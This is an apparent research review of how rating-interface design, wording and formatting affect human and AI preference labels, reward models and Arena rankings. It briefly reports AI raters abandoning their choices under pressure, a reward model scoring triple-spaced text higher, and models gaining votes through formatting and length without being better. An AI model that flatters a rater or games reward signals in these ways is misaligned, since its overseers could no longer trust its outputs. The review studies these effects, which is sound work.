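| Training, then labels on a new task | 10 | partial return yes (p < 0.01); regret no | yes for both |
| Question only | 9 | partial return yes (p < 0.05); regret not significantly | yes for both |
| Question only, in a task with chance events | 10 | not significantly for either target | change in expected return yes; regret mixed |

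Training on regret did not carry over when raters moved from the van to a spaceship with different rewards. Raters trained on regret reported more difficulty focusing than those trained on partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The control group's labels were also close to what regret would predict, which left less room for improvement.

For the task with chance events, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A bad decision could then turn out well, like buying an overpriced lottery ticket and winning. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, so the researchers added a third quantity, the change in expected return, which also reflects where the van ended up. They tried to shift the labels towards this quantity by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The labels did not shift significantly towards it, but did shift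 significantly towards regret (p < 0.05). Rewording a question can therefore change labels in a direction the designer did not expect.

Raters trained on partial return gave labels that fitted the partial-return formula much better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from those labels unexpectedly led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit that Knox and colleagues had proved, which is that partial returns can leave open whether the van should hurry or wander.

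The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest in all but the first experiment. In the question experiment, nine people per group labelled 450 pairs, and the tests treat the pairs as the sample, not the people, so one or two participants with unusual habits could produce a significant result. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing comprehension and attention checks. In the experiment with training on the same task, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

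In the first experiment, the researchers collected extra pairs to help the partial-return method, as Knox and colleagues had done. They got 1,173 of these pairs from people who saw partial returns and only 375 from the control group, so some of the improvement in the learned rewards may come from the extra pairs rather than the display. The effect on the labels themselves is better supported, since it appeared with both displays and in much larger groups.

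### Scores or comparisons

A tool can ask people to score each response separately or to choose between two. Lambert notes that developers usually train on choices, but some build preference labels from scores, for example by pairing a prompt's highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. This works only if people would have chosen the response they scored higher.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of rating the same responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. People scored single responses from 1 to 7. Separately, people chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers treated the response with the higher score as preferred, even when the scores were 5 and 4. On 500 pairs, these inferred preferences matched the direct comparisons only 40.6% of the time.

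Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. In another 14%, the two formats produced opposite winners. These were about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

Much of the disagreement between formats could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choice with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, their published figures give 63% agreement between scores and comparisons. Changing the format therefore seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. The headline result, that the formats disagree on about 60% of pairs, is weak evidence that the format changes what people prefer.

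The format more clearly affects which labels are usable. Scoring produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for direct comparisons. Bansal and colleagues, like many developers, discard ties before training a reward model on comparisons, so the format affects which pairs the model learns from.

They also trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to each of 553 instructions, and people compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate above that of a randomly chosen response.

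| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared responses | Gain when people scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The reversal in the last column is too small to mean much with 553 instructions. But the model trained on comparisons had a clear lead in one format and none in the other. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format could therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

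Annotators' explanations don't show a consistent cause for the difference between scores and comparisons. In one case, people who compared two responses chose the denser one, while people who scored them marked it down for being dense. In a case described in the paper's abstract, people gave the denser response a higher score but preferred accuracy when comparing.

### A choice swapped after the click

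Some tools ask raters to explain their choices, partly to check quality. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much such explanations reveal. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response alone, labeled it as the participant's choice, and asked for a reason. On four of these pages per person, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected.

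Participants raised no objection in their written reasons for 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

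But participants who didn't object hadn't necessarily accepted the swap. Wu used AI models to sort the reasons by which response they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the written reason contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| an objection to the swap | 9% |
| details of the response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| details of the swapped response | 21% |
| only general praise or criticism | 35.5% |

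In about a fifth of the swaps, people clearly defended a response they had rejected. Those who described their original choice may have written from memory and hardly looked at the page. Across the task and a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had never objected on the page.

The experiment shows that a written reason is a poor check on a label, because people can write a plausible one for either response. It does not show that the label was wrong. Participants made their first choice on an ordinary comparison screen, before the swap. Nobody asked them to compare the same pair again, so the results don't show how many would have changed their minds. Wu argues that raters who fail to object leave a corrupted training signal, but that would happen only if the tool replaced the original choice with the swapped one.

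Weak preferences could explain part of the result. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who saw little difference between two responses would have little reason to remember which one they picked.

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped some of the dataset's labels at random before training reward models on them. The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. Flipping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when they were all on the closest pairs, but did much less damage when they were on the clearest pairs.

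So developers who monitor only accuracy could miss many bad labels. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the release. The flipping experiment does not show how many labels a badly designed tool would change, and such a tool would probably not change them at random.

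### When an AI model gives the labels

Many developers use AI models as raters because the models don't get tired and usually give the same label when asked again. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool still influences the labels, using the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment. Seven language models labelled every tweet three times under each of twelve versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model gave both labels in one request (and in which order) or separately, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

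Median agreement between a model's labels and its own earlier labels was 0.91 when nothing changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.76 when only the version changed. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and version.

A researcher who used one model and one version would see little of this variation. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error on the share of offensive tweets is 1.5 percentage points either way. Reiter and colleagues estimate that it grows to 12.8 points once it includes the choice of version and model, and that the margin for hate speech grows from 1.7 points to 17.7. They call the additional variation **instrument uncertainty**. Labeling more tweets would not reduce it, because every new label would come from the same instrument.

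The same change could also shift different models' labels in opposite directions. Presenting six tweets at once raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points on average. The scores poorly predicted which labels people would agree with, and they fell when the same tweets were presented six at a time.

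The same change to the tool can also shift people's and AI models' labels in opposite directions. Putting both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Testing a tool on people therefore doesn't show how it will affect an AI rater. Across versions without confidence scores, the models' shares varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are rough because people and models did not use the same set of versions.

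Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on their labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained models on labels for German TikTok comments about immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of about 26,000 comments as hostile to immigrants when asked in a single question. The share fell to 21.8% when the researchers asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively.

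Classifiers trained on the two-question labels beat classifiers trained on a smaller set of human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. Classifiers trained on the single-question labels did not have this advantage. However, the people who labelled the test comments had answered the same two questions, so the test favoured models trained on the two-question labels. Hakimi and colleagues had chosen the two-question version after a pilot in which human annotators given a single question agreed only slightly more than chance (0.175 on a similar scale).

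AI raters can also be misled about their own choices. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could usually find their original reasoning in the conversation. When they had given only a choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always noticed the error. Models gave in to pressure far more often than they accepted misinformation. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other response much better and asked it to reconsider, a typical model switched 91% of the time.

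### Labels as survey answers

Opinion polls show similar effects. Kern and colleagues mention the classic example of asking whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television versus asking whether it should allow them. The wording changes the results, even though a person with a settled view should give consistent answers. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts.

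Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that human judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. They cite *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, a 2026 paper in which Samantha D'Alonzo, Frauke Kreuter and Serena Booth treat RLHF as a form of survey design. Kreuter also worked on both tweet studies and Booth on the van experiments, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who share this view. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues, in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it desirable norms. Telling raters what their labels are for may therefore affect the labels as much as the tool's layout does.

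The survey view has its fullest statement in Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish four things a label may record:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something.
- A **constructed preference** is an opinion that the person forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater who did not read the response.
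- A **genuine preference** stays much the same when the question returns later or in other words.

Each of these cases calls for a different response. Developers might discard non-attitudes, improve the question when preferences are constructed, and repair the tool when it produces artifacts. Only genuine disagreement is a reason to represent different groups' values separately. Repeating a question can expose non-attitudes and constructed preferences, but not differences in how raters understand the question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

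Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, but they had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the figure does not estimate the share among all labels.

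In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings on three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers did not assign these wordings at random, so the differences are evidence of inconsistency more than of any particular wording's effect.

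They also found that consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful, and that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction rather than averaging out. But the link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

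Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four categories are needed even if a statistical model allows for unreliable raters and wording effects, because no such adjustment can extract a preference that was never there. That seems right in principle, but they have not tested whether removing or downweighting suspect labels produces better reward models. They accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often a more direct task than answering a survey question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

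### From tweets and toy vans to chat

Lambert's remark that the effects of small interface changes are not well studied is still fair for chat. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of a tool for comparing chat responses and then trained a reward model on each group's labels. The tweet study trained models but did not collect preferences. The van study did both, but its task involved coins and sheep rather than chat responses. The studies by Wu and by Bansal and colleagues used chat responses, but did not train their reward models on the labels from their human experiments.

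The size of the effects on tweet labels probably doesn't carry over to comparisons between chat responses. A yes-or-no label depends on how strict the rater is, and the five versions of the tool may mostly have changed that strictness. If a tool makes raters equally stricter about two responses, they will still choose the same one. A seven-point change in the share of tweets labeled hate speech therefore doesn't imply that seven in a hundred preference labels would flip. The tweet results are more relevant to labels for a single response, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or judgments of whether an answer is harmful.

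The rating tool can influence comparisons in a different way, by changing which qualities raters weigh. The van experiments are the best evidence for this because everyone had learned the same rewards. Chat raters have only a general idea of what "helpful" means, not exact values to apply, so the wording can probably influence them more. The specific questions about the van are less likely to transfer to chat, since partial return and regret largely coincide when raters compare single responses.

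Any such influence should be strongest on close pairs, where even a small effect can change the choice. Bansal and colleagues found that people saw less difference between responses when scores and comparisons disagreed. Close pairs are common because developers often compare two responses from the same model. In Wu's flipping experiment, wrong labels did the most damage on close pairs. A tool could therefore leave most labels unchanged and still considerably affect the reward model.

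## Which visible features of a response do raters favour?

A rating tool also determines what each response looks like. A chat model produces a string of characters, and software turns some of them into headings, bold type, links or formulas. This step, called rendering, can make the same response look polished on one screen and broken on another.

### From stored text to screen

Many chat models format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation marks as formatting instructions. A short response might look like this in storage:

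```
### Storing eggs
Keep eggs **in the fridge**:
- raw in the shell: 3 to 5 weeks
- hard-boiled: 1 week

Bacteria multiply as $N = N_0 e^{kt}$.
See [this guide](example.com/eggs).
```

| Part of the response | On a screen that renders it | On a screen that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Storing eggs" in large type | three number signs, then the words |
| Emphasis | "in the fridge" in bold | the words between pairs of asterisks |
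| List | two lines with bullet points | two lines that begin with hyphens |
| Formula | a typeset equation with a raised exponent | dollar signs, a caret and curly braces |
| Link | the words "this guide", which the reader can click | the words in square brackets, then the bare address |

Some rating screens show the raw marks and also lose the line breaks and spacing. Web browsers normally treat a line break or a run of spaces as a single space, so a tool that inserts the stored text directly into a page will show the whole response as one paragraph, with stray hyphens where the list was. Code also loses its indentation, which in Python is part of the program.

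Rendering can also damage text that was correct as written. Standard Markdown italicises a character between asterisks, so a response containing the unspaced product 2\*3\*4 may appear on screen as "234" with an italic 3, and a rater would reasonably mark it down.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *MDEval*, a benchmark of how well models use Markdown, that formulas are not officially part of Markdown, although many websites support them as an extension. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini writes an equation in code that a web page can typeset, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes one in plain characters. The first looks like a textbook equation on a page that typesets formulas, but is harder to read than the second on a page that doesn't. Raters could sensibly prefer different responses on the two pages, and the training data would then contain the same pair of texts with opposite labels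 and nothing to explain why.

The rating tool for *MDEval* has a button that switches between the raw and the rendered text. It records the task, the two models and the verdict, but not which view the rater was using.

It is not known how many labels would change if a tool stopped rendering Markdown, because nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison in which some raters saw chat responses rendered and others saw the same responses raw. The nearest test comes from research on news summaries. *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) mainly tested whether people like summaries drawn as diagrams. As a control, the researchers also took the plain text of each summary, put the first sentence in bold and coloured certain phrases, without changing any words.

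Crowd workers preferred the formatted version 75% of the time as a preview of the article and 65% of the time as a substitute for it. Each figure rests on 40 judgments about just two articles, so chance could explain the 65% share but is unlikely to explain the 75% share. The colours also conveyed information, because they marked phrases that human annotators had used as starting points for the links in the diagrams. The formatted version was compared with clean plain text, which is easier to read than text full of asterisks.

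### Finding the features that go with votes

Most of what researchers know about visible features comes from existing votes. They usually pick a feature, such as length, and check whether responses with more of it win more often. This misses any feature nobody thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies features from the data instead of choosing them in advance.

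Movva and colleagues first converted each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features per dataset, using about four for any one pair. This allows a pair to be described briefly, for example as "A has more emojis, and B is more formal".

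The network doesn't produce words, so a language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the two responses differed. A second model received only this description and judged which response in each of 300 other pairs fitted it better. The researchers dropped any feature whose values did not correlate significantly with these judgments.

Only then did they bring in the votes. For each feature they fitted

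P(A wins) = logistic(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

where β gives the link between the feature and the vote when both responses are equally long. They translated β into a change in the predicted win rate.

In votes from Arena (called LMArena in the paper), Markdown-style headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher at equal length. This formatting appeared in 45% of cases, far more than any other Arena feature the paper highlights. The table shows it beside examples from other datasets. HH-RLHF contains labels that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. In Community Alignment, people from several countries chose among responses a model had written to express different values.

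| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |
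| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Responses with structured formatting and direct, relevant answers got more votes across the datasets. Most other preferences depended on where the votes came from. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. This is not very surprising, because Anthropic paid people to pick the more helpful and honest response for HH-RLHF, whereas the Reddit labels come from upvotes from other users, many of whom were there to be entertained. In the Reddit data, a comment counts as preferred if it got at least twice as many upvotes as another, even if nobody compared the two.

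A dataset can only measure a preference about something that differs between the responses. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, the votes will contain no information about whether raters like bullet points. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, whose collectors both instructed people to have conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately different answers, which differ in content, such as whether a travel tip is cheap or luxurious, but little in style. A developer's choice of which responses to show therefore partly determines which preferences people can express.

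In the sustainability result, annotators were penalising digressions. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The result is easy to misread as hostility to environmentalism, but that explanation is unlikely because about three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

As the paper says, these estimates are correlations. They also exclude questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which Movva and colleagues removed because correctness may dominate those votes and the embeddings probably don't capture it. On the remaining questions, the features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, 60% of the reasons annotators wrote down matched at least one of the response pair's four active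 features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore finds much of what influences votes on matters of opinion. But because it uses the stored text, it can't distinguish a voter who saw bold type from one who saw asterisks.

### Arena's correction for style

If voters reward formatting, a model could climb a vote-based ranking by writing longer answers with more headings, without getting better at the tasks. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction known as style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* presents it as a response to puzzling rankings, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, placed surprisingly high and Claude models placed lower than many users' experience suggested.

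Style control adds a term to the ranking's Bradley-Terry formula for each of four features, namely length, headers, bold elements and lists:

P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature, divided by the sum of the two values and then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 before rescaling for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates the model strengths and the γs together from the votes. A model that wins mostly when its answers are much longer will get a lower strength than it would without the length term, because the fit attributes those wins to length.

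| Terms in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length mattered most. Between two equally strong models, a response one unit longer on the rescaled measure has a 56% chance of winning, while a response with one unit more of lists has a chance of just under 51%. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the fit includes length. Long answers tend to contain lists, so an analysis that includes lists but leaves out length will overstate the effect of lists.

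Even so, the correction moved several models a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

*Overall ranks in August 2024; models with statistically similar scores share a rank.*

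On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

These formatting coefficients look small beside the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found, also at equal length, partly because the scales differ. Movva and colleagues treat headings, lists and bold type as one feature, whereas LMSYS reports each element separately, per unit of difference. LMSYS also estimates a strength for every model, so its style coefficients measure what formatting adds after controlling for which model wrote the response. Movva and colleagues' regression controls only for length. If stronger models also format more, the 19 points include some of the votes those models earned by being better. The 19 points are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much adding headings to a given answer would raise its win rate.

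Style control has a matching weakness. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may actually be better, for instance when they include step-by-step reasoning. Controlling for length then also removes credit for that reasoning. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown, but no results seem to have appeared.

Scale AI uses the same approach for its ranking, which is based on comparisons in a chat application that renders Markdown. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without Markdown, which Scale AI displayed unchanged, and both ranked low. When the fit controlled for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth to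 fifth, but it returned to ninth when the fit also controlled for length and loading time.

Users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, even though loading time isn't a property of the text. Scale AI suggests that users may unconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern instead. One possibility is that the slower models spent more time reasoning. Claude models with extended thinking beat the versions without it on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh, which would be unfair to the extent that the extra thinking improved its answers.

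In 2025 Arena extended its correction to emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena thinks this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Tone can therefore be part of what the user asked for, and correcting for it as if it were only style will misrepresent those votes.

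Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, but doesn't apply the same correction everywhere. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the ranking of search models went back to the ordinary formula by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Other corrections concern how responses are presented more than the responses themselves. Since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left, and also models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each effect to its statistical fit.

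These corrections change the ranking but leave the votes as they were, so a reward model trained directly on the votes also learns raters' preference for length, formatting and responses shown on the left.

### Citations that don't support the claim

It is hard to tell whether voters are rewarding something useful when they favour headings and bold type. Citations are easier to study because they are meant to show that a source supports a claim, and a reader can open the source to check.

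For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues spent seven weeks in spring 2025 running a section of Chatbot Arena in which both models could search the web. They collected more than 12,000 votes, then added features of the responses to a Bradley-Terry model, much as LMSYS had done. Responses won more often when they had more citations (coefficient 0.209) and when they were longer (0.334).

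To check the quality of the citations, the researchers downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations and had a language model split each response into claims. The model then judged whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Raters favoured responses with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and, almost as strongly, those with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

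On its face, this result means that users favoured responses for having citations, whether or not the citations were relevant. Miroyan and colleagues describe the result as correlational, and the two coefficients may be closer than users' actual preferences were. The language model will have misjudged some citations, and random errors bring the coefficients closer together. Some of the citations labelled irrelevant also led to pages on a related topic, or to a source that the response had slightly overstated, and a user might still have found such a page useful. These effects would have to be large, though, to hide a strong preference for citations that support what the response says.

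As with the dead links that Bai and colleagues' raters often preferred, the display showed a sign of support, but raters had to click to check the support itself.

With the number of citations held constant, responses that linked to technology sites such as Stack Overflow, to community blogs or to social media tended to get slightly more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. After looking at rejected responses, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date, as with a query about sports news. But voters can see a site's name without opening the link, so this pattern could arise even if nobody read the cited pages.

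When the researchers tested a search model in the ordinary chat section, they switched off its inline citations to avoid biasing the vote. The model did about as well as its non-search version, winning 26% of votes to 28%, with the rest ties. Leaving the citations on for a random half of users would have provided the controlled test that this area lacks.

### Part of quality, or a stand-in for it?

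One view is that raters are right to favour formatting, because people read chat responses on a screen, often in a hurry, and headings and lists help them find what they need. *MDEval* argues that good Markdown lowers the mental effort of reading. Some developers explicitly ask raters to consider formatting. The rater instructions published with Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) list a "formatting issue" among the defects to tick when a response lacks clarity. A rater who marks down a messy response there is following the instructions, so it would be strange to call the resulting label biased.

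On the other view, raters rely on formatting instead of checking whether an answer is correct. A tidy answer with headings looks like the work of someone who knows the subject, and raters can see that it is tidy much faster than they can check it.

Both could be true of the same vote, and most of the evidence above fits either, but two results favour the first view. In the Search Arena votes, the coefficient for length was less than half as large for questions that ask for a single fact (0.156) as it was overall. It should have been about the same if voters simply equated length with quality, so they apparently wanted long answers mainly where a long answer was useful. *Summarization with Graphical Elements* provides the other result. Before giving their preferences, the workers answered questions about the content, and in 72.5% of cases they reported relying mainly on the formatted version,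 although the plain one contained the same words. That suggests the formatting helped them find things, but the evidence is their own report, and nobody measured how long they took.

The citation result supports the second view. If raters favoured citations because they help the reader, irrelevant citations should have lost their appeal, but they kept nearly all of it. The second view also fits the finding by Malaviya and colleagues that raters who knew more about the user justified fewer choices by style, as we would expect if raters rely on style when they have little else to judge by.

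People also differ in how much formatting they want. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators went against the strong majority preference for lists and favoured paragraphs. Opinions varied more on this than on any other feature in the dataset. In the draft paper *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) likewise finds that Arena users' tastes differ mainly on readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. This much disagreement is hard to explain if lists make every text easier to read, or if everyone takes them as a sign of expertise. Some of the preference is probably just taste, so a label that accurately records one rater's liking for lists is wrong for a reader who likes prose.

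The two views make different predictions about bad answers. Formatting that helps people read should also help them notice mistakes, so it should raise a wrong answer's rating less than a right one's, and might even lower it. In the programming task by Wen and colleagues, for example, evaluators caught the error in a readable program. Formatting that merely looks competent should help right and wrong answers alike.

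None of the analyses of votes can test whether a list's effect on raters depends on the answer being correct. Style control adds the same amount for a list whether the answer is right or wrong, and Movva and colleagues excluded the questions with known answers, which a test would need. The effect is also hard to guess, because it could easily go in opposite directions for a recipe and a proof.

An experiment would have to vary the formatting while keeping the content fixed, which is difficult. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which documents AI search agents choose to cite, had a model write the same facts once as prose and once with headings and lists. Only 36% of the sentences in the structured versions also appeared word for word in the prose, so any difference in citations could come from the wording. A tool can avoid this problem by showing the same stored text with its Markdown rendered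 or as raw text. Raters would also need to see a third version with the Markdown marks removed, because a preference for the rendered text might otherwise only reflect a dislike of visible asterisks.

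## Do reward models learn these features, and does training amplify them?

Raters' preference for lists affects a chatbot only if the reward model learns it. The reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, so any text feature that helps predict those choices can raise a response's score, whether or not the feature influenced the rater.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, checked 2,500 pairs from the AI company Skywork's preference dataset, which many open reward models use. When only one of the two responses was structured, for example as a list, the structured one was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could use only this feature would minimise the Bradley-Terry penalty by giving structure a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points. The bonus would be the same whether raters liked structure itself or better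 answers were more often structured.

The reward model takes the whole text as input, so it could learn to reward whatever made those answers better. But a list is much easier to detect than a sound argument, so the model will probably also learn to reward the list itself.

### What raters see and what reward models read

The rater judges a screen, while the reward model reads a string of characters. Some features are available to only one of them.

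| Who can detect the feature | Examples | Can it influence a human label? | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | length, wording, lists and bold type on a screen that renders them | yes | it rises or falls with the feature, as far as the feature predicts choices |
| Only the rater | page layout, loading speed, side of the screen, images missing from the training data | yes | gaps between scores shrink, or text that tends to accompany the feature gets the credit |
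| Only the reward model | markup that the screen hides, repeated spaces | no | nothing, unless the feature tends to accompany something that raters saw |

Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a 1-point gap in reward. If a fifth of them start always choosing the answer on the left, and the tool assigns sides at random, the share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.78, so the better answer still scores higher. Loading speed can do more damage because it isn't random across models. Scale AI's users tended to prefer slower responses, so a reward model trained on their votes could learn to favour the writing style of slow models, even without data on loading times.

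An AI rater usually reads the same string as the reward model, so hidden markup and extra spaces can influence its labels directly.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that a reward model seems to prefer something human raters couldn't see. The model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first at the time on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025). The researchers had one language model propose features that high-scoring responses might share, and others rewrite responses to add or remove each feature. They then looked for features that raised the reward model's score but that an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disliked.

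One such feature was triple spaces between words. On questions about the assistant's political opinions, the extra spaces raised the reward model's score by an average of 0.41 points in one batch, equivalent to a 60% predicted chance of beating the normally spaced version. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The extra spaces also raised the score on most, but not all, conversational topics that call for plain text.

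People rating responses on a web page probably did not teach the model this directly, because browsers collapse repeated spaces. Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause. Perhaps the training data contained so few responses like this that the model's scores for them are an accident of how it extrapolates.

### How a few biased pairs spread through training

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic study of formatting in preference data. It covered seven patterns: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure". The table compares how often four of them appeared in Arena votes, which people cast, and in AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 picks the winner.

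| Pattern | Arena, preferred | Arena, rejected | AlpacaEval, preferred | AlpacaEval, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
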